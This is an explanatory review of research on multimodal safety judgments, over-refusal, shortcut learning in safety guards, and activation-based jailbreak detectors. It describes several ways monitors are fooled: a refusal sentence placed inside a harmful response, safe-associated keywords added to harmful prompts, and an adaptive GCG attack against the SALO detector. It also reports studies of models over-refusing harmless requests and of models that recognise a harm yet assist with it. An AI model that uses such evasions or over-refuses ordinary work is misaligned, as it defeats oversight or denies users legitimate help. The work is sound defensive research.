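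SSU-Bench is small and its image pairs use synthetic pictures, so the researchers also tested on MSSBench, a benchmark from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It pairs one request with a safe and an unsafe scene, for example a question about practising running, shown with either a clear path or the edge of a cliff. The two scenes are separate pictures, so their visual tokens cannot be matched, but the text after them can. On the 600 pairs in the chat part of the benchmark, each main model's handoff layer was within one layer of its position on SSU-Bench. The verdict direction from SSU-Bench also changed the verdicts on MSSBench.

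These results come only from pairs that the models judged correctly, because a pair with the same verdict on both inputs has no difference to recover. The three main models judged 107, 72 and 191 of the 600 MSSBench pairs correctly, while Gemma-4 judged only 22 correctly and Muse Glimmer only 37. The three stages describe how a model reaches a correct verdict, but all five models misjudged most of the pairs.

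### Hazards that the model can see but misses

The failures on SSU-Bench were mostly not failures of perception:

| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct safety verdict on both images (of 60 pairs) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Correct perception answer on both images (of 60 pairs) | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard seen according to the perception question | 19 | 30 | 12 |

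In total, the models judged 78 unsafe images safe, and in 61 of those cases they answered the perception question correctly. A habit of answering "Yes" does not explain this, because in 54 of the 61 cases the model also answered correctly for the safe image. But the perception question mentions the hazard ("Is there a fork inside the toaster?"), whereas the safety instruction leaves the model to find it by itself. The 61 cases therefore show that the model could detect the hazard when asked about it, but not that it did so while judging safety.

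To find where the information was lost, the researchers measured how much the hidden states for the safe and unsafe inputs differed along the direction typical of correctly judged pairs. They used 59 of the 61 cases, excluding two in which the model had also judged the safe image unsafe. At the edited region, the difference was as large as in correctly judged pairs. In the text after the image, it was only 9% to 20% as large under the safety instruction, but 75% to 85% as large under the perception question. So the evidence was present in the visual tokens, and the model could pass it on when the question required it.

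Attention helps to explain the loss. Attention from the text after the image to the edited region was lower in the missed cases than in correctly judged pairs. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, it was also lower for the hazard-free versions of those images. This attention therefore seems to depend more on the scene and the request than on the hazard.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary replies. The researchers inspected 200 unsafe replies by Qwen3-VL-8B to requests that became harmful only in combination with an image. In 63% of them, the model responded to the risky element without recognising why it was risky. For example, one reply identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. In the other 37%, the model seemed to overlook the risky element.

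Xiao and colleagues also report that risky visual tokens received 2.98% of the attention to the image, while harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to the text. The two figures are hard to compare because an image usually has many more tokens than a request. If the risky object covered 3% of the image, evenly spread attention would also give it about 3%. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing a region's share of attention by its share of the visual tokens.

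A model can attend to the right region of an image and still answer incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied general questions about images and found that the deeper layers often focused on the relevant region even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting that region improved accuracy, so the models had been underusing evidence they already attended to.

### Strengthening attention to selected visual tokens

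If information about a hazard is lost between the image and the text after it, strengthening the connection between them should recover some of the missed hazards. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues first tried this using the known location of the edit. They multiplied the attention weights from the text to the edited region by 16, before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. This recovered 19 of the 59 missed hazards, compared with 10 when they strengthened attention to the same number of random tokens.

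A deployed model has no outline around the hazard, so their repair has to choose the tokens itself. For each visual token $v$, it calculates what the attention heads would add to the text's hidden states if they read only that token:

$$s_v = \sum_{h} \big(W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, x_{h,v}\big) \cdot \bar{d}_h$$

Here $x_{h,v}$ is the input to attention at layer $h$ for that token, and the matrices $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ turn it into the attention output. The vector $\bar{d}_h$, estimated from correctly judged pairs, points from safe towards unsafe in the text after the image. A high score means reading the token would push the text towards an unsafe verdict.

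The repair takes the 10% of visual tokens with the highest scores and multiplies the attention weights from the text to those tokens by 32. If $w$ is the selected tokens' original share of attention, their new share is

$$w' = \frac{32w}{1 - w + 32w}$$

so a share of 2% would become about 40%. The repair does this in the layers up to about the handoff layer and needs no training.

The researchers chose the settings on one half of the image pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The repair recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards and raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180. Four alternatives did worse:

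| Method | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) |
|---|---|
| Strengthening the selected visual tokens | 32 |
| Judging more inputs unsafe by shifting the threshold on $z$ | 18 |
| Steering the final token towards unsafe | 14 |
| Strengthening equally many random visual tokens | about 14 |
| Strengthening all visual tokens | 12 |

When the researchers strengthened the same tokens only in later layers, they recovered one hazard. This is good evidence that they had found the layers where the information was lost.

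The repair also made the models flag 15 of the 142 safe SSU-Bench images they had previously judged correctly. Shifting the threshold instead caused 12 such false alarms for a much smaller gain, so the repair did more than make the models more likely to flag images in general.

The side effects were clearer on MSSBench, where the researchers applied the repair without adjusting it:

| Images judged unsafe, before and after the repair | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Gemma-3 |
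|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images (of 600) | 111 → 144 | 74 → 196 | 242 → 361 |
| Safe images (of 600) | 5 → 12 | 5 → 20 | 60 → 95 |

Across the three models, the repair raised the share of unsafe images caught from 24% to 39% and the share of safe images flagged from 4% to 7%. That is a good trade-off if safe and unsafe requests are equally common, as they are in the benchmark. If only 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe, however, the repair would catch about 15 more unsafe requests and wrongly flag about 310 more safe ones. A developer might still use it to select requests for a second check, but refusing every flagged request would reject many safe ones.

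The repair also requires access to the model's attention weights, and the researchers tested it on yes-or-no verdicts, not on ordinary replies.

### A safety verdict is not a refusal

The instruction in SSU-Bench is to judge safety and not to answer the user. In normal use, nobody asks for a verdict, and the model has to consider safety while it tries to help. Zhou and colleagues found that this difference strongly affected how models available in 2024 handled safety. When GPT-4o simply answered the requests in the chat part of MSSBench, it responded safely in only 19.8% of the unsafe situations, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so in 43.5%. When asked explicitly to classify safety, the models recognised more of the unsafe situations but also treated more of the safe ones as dangerous.

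*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 2,902 harmful requests about first-person videos and found that they often recognised a harm and assisted with it anyway. The study scored understanding separately from refusal. To count as understanding, a model had to identify what the user intended to do and give a largely correct account of who could be harmed, how, and with what consequence.

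Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues checked whether their verdict direction affects ordinary replies. They removed the safety instruction, let the models answer the requests in the image pairs, and pushed the hidden states towards unsafe from the handoff layer. The share of replies that warned of a risk, advised caution or declined rose from 42–53% to 60–82%, depending on the model. Random directions of the same size left it at 46–48%. In one case, Gemma-3 approved of a helmet for mountain biking before steering, but afterwards told the user not to wear it because it was damaged.

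This only loosely connects the verdict to what a model does when it isn't asked for one. Most of the warnings may not be refusals, and the percentages combine replies to safe and unsafe images, so some of the increase may be needless caution. Xiao and colleagues measured the probability of refusal words at the start of the reply, which is closer to measuring refusal. They took the difference in hidden states between openly harmful requests, which the models refused, and image-dependent ones, which the models answered. Adding this difference to the hidden states made the models more likely to refuse the image-dependent requests. It generally made them more likely to refuse harmless requests too, though much less so when it was added at certain layers just before those where the refusal signal was strongest.

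Ordinary refusals also depend on influences that cancel out when paired images are compared, such as the presence of any image at all. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added an empty white image to requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and more lenient in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B, for instance, refused 40.0% of a set of harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it.

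In most of these settings, the image came after the request, so it could not have changed the hidden states over the request's words. Blocking later positions from attending to the visual tokens removed all or part of the effect in four of the five models tested. The visual tokens therefore influenced refusal even though the images showed no hazard. Both images in an SSU-Bench pair would have this general effect, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

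## Behavioural tests: errors caused by single words and phrases

Zhang and colleagues compared refusals with and without a blank image, which required no access to the models' weights or hidden states. Anyone who can send requests to a model, even a closed one, can test a word or phrase the same way.

### Changing one cue and keeping the meaning

Suppose that a programmer asks, "How can I kill a Python process?" "Kill" is the usual term for stopping a program, but a model may refuse. To find out whether the word caused the refusal, a tester can replace "kill" with "stop" and ask again. Models often respond differently to identical inputs, so the tester has to repeat both versions and compare the rates. If $T(x)$ is the edited version of request $x$, the average effect over $n$ requests is

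$$\Delta_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P(\text{refuse} \mid T(x_i)) - P(\text{refuse} \mid x_i)\Big]$$

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, apply this measure to guards, which are separate models that judge whether a request, response or action is harmful. Here the guards decided whether to block an AI agent's next action. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of safe actions when a certain tag appeared in the agent's record, and 0.4% when it did not. But rewording the tag reduced blocking of safe actions by only 17 percentage points. A placebo edit that changed just the spacing reduced it by 3 points.

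The correlation therefore greatly overstated the effect of the tag's wording. Much of the remaining difference may come from the suspicious text inside the tags, which the edit left in place. GPT-5.6 Luna also blocked safe actions 10 points more often when the tag was present, but rewording the tag had no average effect on its decisions. The edit also changed the meaning slightly, because the new tag described the text as untrusted.

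### Harmless requests with alarming words

Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2024 to measure over-refusal of requests like the one about Python. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Testers need both sets because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts.

Results also depend on what counts as a refusal. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) detects refusals by searching for stock phrases at the start of replies, and reports that models trained in two different ways refused 6% to 7% of the safe prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) use a judge model that also counts partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures to comply.

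Kim and Kim wanted to know whether the wording of refusals in training data causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Safety answers in the training data | Complied with safe XSTest prompts | Complied with harmful prompts (two benchmarks) |
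|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason, then the stock refusal | 60% | 2%, 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% |

A model trained on stock refusals followed by reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while a model trained on reasons alone gave an explanation. Both refused to help blow up a house.

Every row used the same training requests, so alarming words in those requests cannot by themselves explain the differences. Kim and Kim argue that a stock refusal teaches a model to associate refusing with surface features of a request, whereas a reason teaches it to attend to the content. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than generic ones (80% compliance with safe prompts against 66%). Most of the gain from training on reasons alone seems to have come from the model getting better at telling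 safe requests from harmful ones, rather than becoming more permissive, because the two models did about equally well on four benchmarks of jailbreak-style requests. Compliance did rise slightly on one benchmark of harmful requests.

### Keyword bias in safety classifiers

Guards that classify prompts can make similar mistakes. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that were unusually common under one label in a guard's training data. They scored each word $w$ and label $y$ by local mutual information:

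$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

A frequent word scores high if it occurs mostly under one label. In the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model with 7 billion parameters, the five words or symbols most associated with safe prompts were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words associated with harmful prompts included "Write", "Generate" and "Create". Much of the data is synthetic, and its safe prompts tend to be questions while its harmful ones tend to be commands.

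The researchers then added safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. A second guard, NemoGuard, wrongly accepted up to 135 of them, and WildGuard up to 20. Judging by their accuracy on the same benchmark, NemoGuard would make about 40 mistakes without the added words and WildGuard about 5. Both guards also flagged meaningless word lists more often when the lists contained more harmful-associated words, but such lists are unlike anything a user would write.

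To see whether the bias matters for ordinary prompts, Tasawong and colleagues compared six benchmarks with different mixtures of keywords. In WildGuard's training data, safe prompts consisted of 33% safe-associated and 17% harmful-associated words. Three of the benchmarks show the pattern. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, and F1 combines the two:

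| Benchmark | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harmful-associated words in safe prompts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29% | 13% | 98.4% | 91.5% | 94.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 18% | 28% | 92.6% | 85.1% | 88.7 |
| ORBench | 15% | 30% | 39.9% | 99.2% | 56.9 |

XSTest has a similar keyword mixture to the training data, and WildGuard wrongly flagged only about 3 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. On ORBench, where the mixture is reversed, most of the prompts WildGuard flagged were safe. These results fit the researchers' explanation. The WildGuardTest result fits it less well, because that benchmark's safe prompts have nearly the same keyword mixture as ORBench's, yet WildGuard's precision was still 92.6%. ORBench's safe prompts were also meant to look toxic, so they are harder in other ways.

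The harmful prompts in XSTest are stronger evidence that WildGuard does not merely count keywords. They contain even more safe-associated words (36%) than the safe prompts, yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

Finally, the researchers tried to remove the bias without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, ran the guard on the result, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. Reducing the influence of harmful-associated words raised average precision across the benchmarks from 69.2% to 73.9% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 89.1%. Doing the same for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%. The best F1 was 80.8, up from the original 79.6.

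The small gain suggests that the same words had supported many correct decisions. The method is also crude. A shuffled prompt about a bomb still contains "bomb", so subtracting its score removes some legitimate evidence along with the bias.

### Refusal wording that makes a harmful response look safe

Some guards judge a response together with the prompt, so their input may include another model's refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train such guards. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 had the label "harmful". A guard could learn from these labels to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, but a response can open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content.

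The researchers took responses that were labelled harmful, inserted a refusal sentence, and left everything else unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and three control sentences, one of which stated that Paris is the capital of France. The table shows how often at least one of the three changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful, when placed at the start of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest:

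| Guard | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

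Without the refusal sentences, WildGuard recognised only 67.4% of the responses as harmful, so the sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. On another benchmark, refusal sentences at the end of a response rather than the start reversed WildGuard's verdict on 59.4% of the harmful responses.

More complete refusals had larger effects. "I cannot" changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts and a full refusal sentence changed 21.4%, while "fulfill your request" alone changed none. The guards trained on the two audited datasets were generally the most vulnerable. Refusal sentences affected the two Nemotron guards little more than the controls did. Their training data had more varied safe responses, such as explanations of harm and offers of other help. This supports the idea that the training data caused the problem, though the guards also differ in other ways.

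To find the components involved in the errors, Feng and colleagues froze each guard's weights and learned an on-off switch for every attention head and MLP neuron. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's correct verdicts, and those switched off had to reproduce its mistaken ones. The researchers then permanently removed the switched-off components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. They did this for seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models.

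The average rate of changed verdicts on WildGuardTest fell by 79%, from 16.4% to 3.4%. The switches were trained only on refusals at the start of a response, but removing the components also helped when the refusal came in the middle or at the end. The guards still recognised genuine refusals, with F1 changing by at most 2.1 points. In WildGuard, removing heads alone left 16.0% of verdicts vulnerable. Removing neurons alone reduced this to zero but cut the F1 for detecting harm from 75.9 to 41.6.

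Some of the improvement may come from the guards flagging more responses of every kind. For Llama Guard 3 8B, recall rose from 62% to 77% and F1 from 71 to 74, which implies that precision fell from about 83% to 71%. A guard that flags more responses overall is harder to trick into labelling a harmful one safe, even if it still relies on refusal wording.

### Suppressing attention heads to reduce over-refusal

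Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, also intervened on attention heads, but in chat models that refuse too much. They wrote pairs such as "How can I kill a process?" and "How can I kill someone?", which share a verb and differ in the noun. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, they compared how much attention the last input token gave to the two nouns:

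$$S_{l,h} = \text{average of}\;\big(A_{l,h}^{\text{harmless noun}} - A_{l,h}^{\text{harmful noun}}\big)$$

The heads with the highest attention scores are called hypersensitive because they are hypothesised to link harmless objects with refusal. The scores don't establish that link, so the evidence has to come from suppressing the heads.

The method intervenes only when a refusal seems likely. If $h_1$ is the hidden state of the first output token, $h_{\text{ref}}$ the average embedding of some common refusal phrases, and $\bar h$ the average embedding of the input, the trigger is

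$$\Delta\text{sim} = \cos(h_1, h_{\text{ref}}) - \cos(h_1, \bar h)$$

This measure is defined using the first output token and an average over the whole input, so it can indicate that the model is about to refuse but not that "kill" is the reason. An appendix nevertheless describes it as a score for each input token that identifies which tokens trigger refusal.

When the score passes a threshold, the method shrinks or reverses the output of the selected heads. It also combines the model's word scores with those it produces under a strict safety prompt. The first figure in each cell is for the safety-trained model without the method, and the second is with it:

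| Model | Answered safe XSTest prompts | Answered safe ORBench prompts | Responded safely to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73% → 83% | 72% → 87% | 72% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 92% | 34% → 87% | 95% → 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% → 99% | 59% → 86% | 93% → 90% |

Over-refusal fell a great deal, but the safety scores of the two larger models dropped by three points. In Llama, suppressing the heads without the safety prompt raised the XSTest figure to 92% but lowered safety to 86%. In one example, this made a model repeat a hateful claim about Islam that it had previously rejected. With the full method, the model rejected the claim again.

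In a separate comparison, suppressing the selected heads cut over-refusal from 52% to 13% and safety from 99% to 88%. Suppressing heads that earlier work had linked to general safety cut over-refusal to 21% and safety to 68%. The selected heads therefore seem to contribute more to mistaken refusals than to justified ones, but the two kinds of refusal are not fully separate.

Harmful requests that closely resemble harmless ones remain difficult. With the full method, Llama responded safely to 84% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 90% of the broader set of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to the broader set and may have missed some harmful ones that began with a refusal, since refusal wording can mislead it.

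### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A guard can also reach the right verdict but give the wrong reason. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied guards that explain their verdicts on combinations of image and text, mostly memes. They split each explanation into claims about the image and checked each claim against the image. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned without special tools, the image supported 73% to 81% of its claims, depending on the dataset.

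The researchers then compared the stated reason for each verdict with the dataset's annotations, using only explanations that described the image correctly. Some guards correctly called a meme harmful but named the wrong target or the wrong kind of harm. On a set of memes about LGBTQ+ topics, a method that lets the model crop and inspect the image raised accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%, but the score for correct reasons, which also covers harm that the guard invented or overlooked, fell from 72.7 to 65.3.

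These results show that the explanations are unreliable, but they don't show which part of the input caused the verdict. A model may respond to one cue but mention another in its explanation. To check, a tester could edit the person or symbol that the explanation names and see whether the verdict changes.

To fix this, the researchers trained the model to use image tools only when doing so made its claims more accurate. On the same memes, the share of supported claims rose from 75.7% to 95.8%, and the score for correct reasons rose from 72.7 to 78.5. On another dataset, supported claims rose from 76.4% to 97.0%, but the score for reasons rose only from 76.6 to 76.8, so describing an image accurately is evidently not enough to explain why it is harmful.

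### Shortcut or decisive evidence?

Errors like these suggest that models learn shortcuts, but a few words may also be enough to judge most requests. "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" differ in one word, and any competent reader would rely on it. Showing through deletion or gradients that a refusal depends on one word therefore doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

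The same word can be both informative and overused. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 training requests containing "kill" are harmful. A model that always refuses them will be right 95% of the time in training and wrong on every safe XSTest prompt with that word. To tell whether a model has learned such a rule, a tester has to separate the word from the meaning:

| Edit | If the model relies on the word | If the model relies on the meaning |
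|---|---|---|
| "Kill a Python process" becomes "stop a Python process" | It stops refusing | Its answer stays the same |
| "Kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person" | It refuses both | It refuses only the second |
| A harmful request loses its alarming words but keeps its purpose | It may comply | It still refuses |

By this standard, the refusal-cue experiments are good evidence of a shortcut, because the harmful content stayed the same and control sentences had much less effect. The training experiments by Kim and Kim also support this conclusion. The keyword study supports a more mixed account, in which WildGuard relies too much on certain words but also needs them for many correct verdicts and can often disregard them.

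Removing predictive words is a less decisive test, since it may also remove the harmful meaning. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing them reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes were ranking most harmless prompts above harmful ones, rather than just lacking information. The paper therefore also used harmless and malicious prompts with shared vocabulary, which exposed further weaknesses.

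Changing one word at a time can miss a combination of words that triggers a refusal, as can deleting one token at a time. For the request about the neighbour's lock, a tester would have to change "neighbour's" and "without the key" separately and together.

If a model's weights are available, researchers can also test when it makes its decision. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as known shortcuts, and found attention heads that pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. For the question about Python, a researcher could measure the refusal signal just after "kill" and again after "process". If the signal stayed equally strong, the model would be making little use of the word that makes the request harmless.

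## Detectors that read hidden states across the prompt

Measuring a refusal or harm signal after every word of a request gives a series of numbers. To stop a jailbreak, a detector has to turn those numbers into a single decision about whether to flag the request. These detectors, usually called probes or activation monitors, read the model's hidden states, so only someone who runs the model can use them. They take little extra computation because the model has already produced those states.

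### The maximum and the mean

Suppose a prompt fills 200 positions and a probe scores each one for harm. On harmless text, the scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful request raises the score by 5 at only two positions.

Averaging makes this signal hard to detect. The mean rises by only 10/200 = 0.05, while the mean of 200 harmless scores varies with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A threshold on the mean that flags 10% of harmless prompts catches about 28% of the harmful ones. A threshold of 3.28 on the maximum has the same false positive rate but catches more than 99% of the harmful prompts.

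The mean does better than the maximum when the signal is spread out. If harm raised all 200 scores by 0.2 instead, the mean would catch about 94% of harmful prompts and the maximum about 19%. Choosing how to combine positions (pooling) therefore means guessing how concentrated the signal is.

The maximum also becomes less reliable as prompts get longer, because each extra position is another chance of a high score. The threshold of 3.28 flags 10% of harmless prompts with 200 positions and $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of those with 2,000.

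A common compromise is to average over a short window and then take the highest average. If a signal of height $a$ lasts for $k$ positions in a window of $M$, it exceeds the noise in that window by a factor of $ak/\sqrt{M}$. For a signal of height 5, the factor is 5 without averaging. With a window of 16, it falls to 2.5 if the signal lasts two positions and rises to 20 if it lasts all 16. Averaging therefore weakens brief spikes and strengthens sustained signals.

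### How SALO combines layers and positions

Hu and colleagues built the detector SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) after their patching experiments. It looks for local signals like the one just after the harmful word. SALO takes the hidden states at every position from 11 middle layers, which are layers 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. These states form a grid with layers as rows, positions as columns and one vector in each cell.

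SALO slides small filters over this grid and computes the same weighted sum at every place, an operation called convolution. Each filter covers three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring positions. Leaving out a normalization step, the output of filter $k$ with a width of $w$ positions is

$$v_k = \max_{l,\,i}\; \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c_k + \sum_{a=0}^{2}\sum_{b=0}^{w-1} K_{k,a,b} \cdot x_{i+b}^{(l+a)}\Big)$$

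where $K$ and $c$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The maximum keeps the filter's strongest match and discards where it occurred. A final linear layer combines the outputs of all the filters into one score.

The researchers trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from two public safety datasets. They removed prompts marked as jailbreaks and prompts longer than 400 tokens, and didn't deliberately include any of the attacks used in the tests. SALO's success against those attacks therefore depends mostly on what it learned from ordinary harmful requests.

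### Detection rates on three models

Hu and colleagues compared SALO with four other defences: a linear probe on the hidden states, SmoothLLM, a perplexity filter and GradSafe. SmoothLLM makes random changes to the input, and the perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. GradSafe (Xie and colleagues, 2024) pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure", computes gradients with respect to the model's weights, and checks how closely they resemble the gradients for known harmful prompts.

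The researchers set each threshold so that it flagged 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest, then left it unchanged. The attacks were prefilling, which supplies the start of a compliant answer, GCG, which adds an adversarial suffix, and AutoDAN, which produces fluent jailbreak prompts. Each cell gives the percentage detected for Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1, in that order:

| Defence | Plain harmful requests | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
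|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0 / 1.5 / 0 | 39.2 / 0 / 43.7 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 32.8 / 0 / 67.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 94.4 / 58.1 / 81.7 | 57.9 / 42.9 / 66.5 | 94.6 / 55.8 / 80.6 | 82.0 / 1.6 / 72.0 |
| GradSafe | 99.4 / 88.1 / 100 | 0 / 1.7 / 12.0 | 17.7 / 36.7 / 76.4 | 10.0 / 2.0 / 76.0 |
| Linear probe | 99.0 / 98.7 / 93.4 | 96.5 / 68.1 / 87.3 | 82.9 / 71.0 / 64.2 | 99.2 / 32.0 / 98.8 |
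| SALO | 99.0 / 99.0 / 98.3 | 99.4 / 99.4 / 98.8 | 88.3 / 96.5 / 85.4 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 100 |

SALO was the only defence that detected at least 85% of prompts in every cell. Its advantage over the linear probe was largest on Mistral, where it detected 96.5% of GCG prompts against the probe's 71.0%, and 98.8% of AutoDAN prompts against 32.0%. The two were much closer on Qwen. SALO was no better than the linear probe at separating safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. The probe had a higher AUROC on Mistral (0.970 against 0.932) and about the same on Llama.

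These rates count every attack attempt, including those the model refused by itself. Without any defence, Llama resisted 88.3% of the GCG prompts, so 11.7% succeeded. SALO missed 14.6% of the GCG prompts, which could include all the successful ones. The AutoDAN result on Mistral is more informative because the model resisted only 3.2% of those prompts. SALO missed 1.2%, so at most 1.2% of attempts both succeeded and went undetected.

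GradSafe did well on plain requests but poorly on most of the attacks. Hu and colleagues explain that an attack makes "Sure" a natural reply, so the gradient that would normally oppose it shrinks, much like the saturation described earlier. A smaller gradient can't be the whole explanation, though, because GradSafe compares the directions of gradients, not their lengths. The attacks must also change the direction, for instance by leaving mostly components unrelated to refusal.

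### Replacing the maximum with the mean

To see which parts of SALO mattered, the researchers tested two simpler versions on Llama 3.1:

| Version | AUROC on XSTest | Plain requests | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SALO | 0.948 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Filters that cover a single cell | 0.953 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 80.0% | 98.0% |
| Mean instead of maximum | 0.902 | 92.7% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 0% |

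Replacing the maximum with the mean reduced detection of AutoDAN from 100% to 0%, even after the researchers recalibrated the threshold. They attribute this to dilution, as in the example with 200 positions. AutoDAN prompts tend to be long, whereas a GCG suffix adds little text, so dilution would also explain why detection of GCG fell by only ten points. Breaking down the results by prompt length would test this explanation.

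Averaging can also fail in the opposite way. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all positions and measured the result along a fixed direction from harmless to harmful prompts. On Llama, this detector flagged every GCG, prefilling and AutoDAN prompt but only 31.7% of plain harmful requests, and its AUROC on XSTest was 0.49, about the same as guessing. It was probably responding to something unusual in the attack prompts rather than to harm.

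The wider filters contributed less than the maximum did. Single-cell filters were slightly better on three of the five measures and clearly worse only on GCG. The exact layers also mattered little as long as they covered the middle of the network. On Llama, layers 5 to 18 worked slightly better than the original 5 to 15, while layers 3 to 12 reduced detection of AutoDAN to 90.8%.

### Why later text cannot erase an earlier signal

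Hu and colleagues argue that an adversarial suffix can change a model's answer but not the hidden states over the request before it, because later text never affects earlier positions. Any match that a filter finds entirely within the request therefore stays the same. The suffix can raise the maximum by adding a stronger match elsewhere, but it can't lower the maximum below the value already reached in the request. If a detector uses the mean instead, a long enough suffix will dilute any signal.

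Even so, a suffix can lower SALO's final score. The linear layer may give some filters negative weights because their patterns are typical of harmless prompts. A suffix that strongly produces those patterns could offset the evidence of harm in the request. A suffix can also change the states at the chat-template tokens that follow it.

The argument covers only text that comes after the request. Words placed before the request can change every hidden state at the request's tokens, and rewording changes the request itself. The evidence that SALO works against AutoDAN therefore comes from the test results, not from the argument. The argument also fails for the diffusion models described earlier.

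SALO also depends on the model recognising the harm. If a request is encoded in a format such as Base64 and the model doesn't decode it internally, SALO may have no signal to detect. Hu and colleagues suggest decoding such inputs first or adding an external filter.

### A small adaptive test

A detector that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed to evade it. Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with an adaptive version of GCG that had full access to the model and the detector:

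| Attack on 70 prompts | Detected | Harmful answer | Harmful answer and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 98.6% | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| Adaptive GCG | 84.3% | 7.0% | 1.4% |

The adaptive attack avoided detection more often, but it also elicited fewer harmful answers. In one example, the suffix distracted the model from a request about manipulating financial markets, and the reply was about a programming tool. The researchers conclude that the signal is so closely tied to the harmful meaning that suppressing one destroys the other.

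That is a strong conclusion to draw from 70 prompts. The 1.4% is a single prompt, a request to review a product the writer had never used, and the 95% confidence interval runs from close to 0% to about 8%. The attack ran for only 50 steps, with one setting that strongly favoured evasion over a harmful answer. A more balanced setting or a longer search might have achieved both. The sample may also have been easy to detect, since SALO caught 98.6% of ordinary GCG prompts here but 88.3% in the main test on the same model.

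### Reading a single position

A detector that reads one well-chosen position needs no pooling. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last token of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, not by whether the model refuses. They based a detector called Latent Guard on that position, so it can flag a request even when the model is about to comply. On Qwen2, it recognised 75% of persuasion prompts (harmful requests accompanied by arguments for complying), compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But the last token of the instruction comes after any suffix in the user's message, so a suffix can alter the hidden state there.

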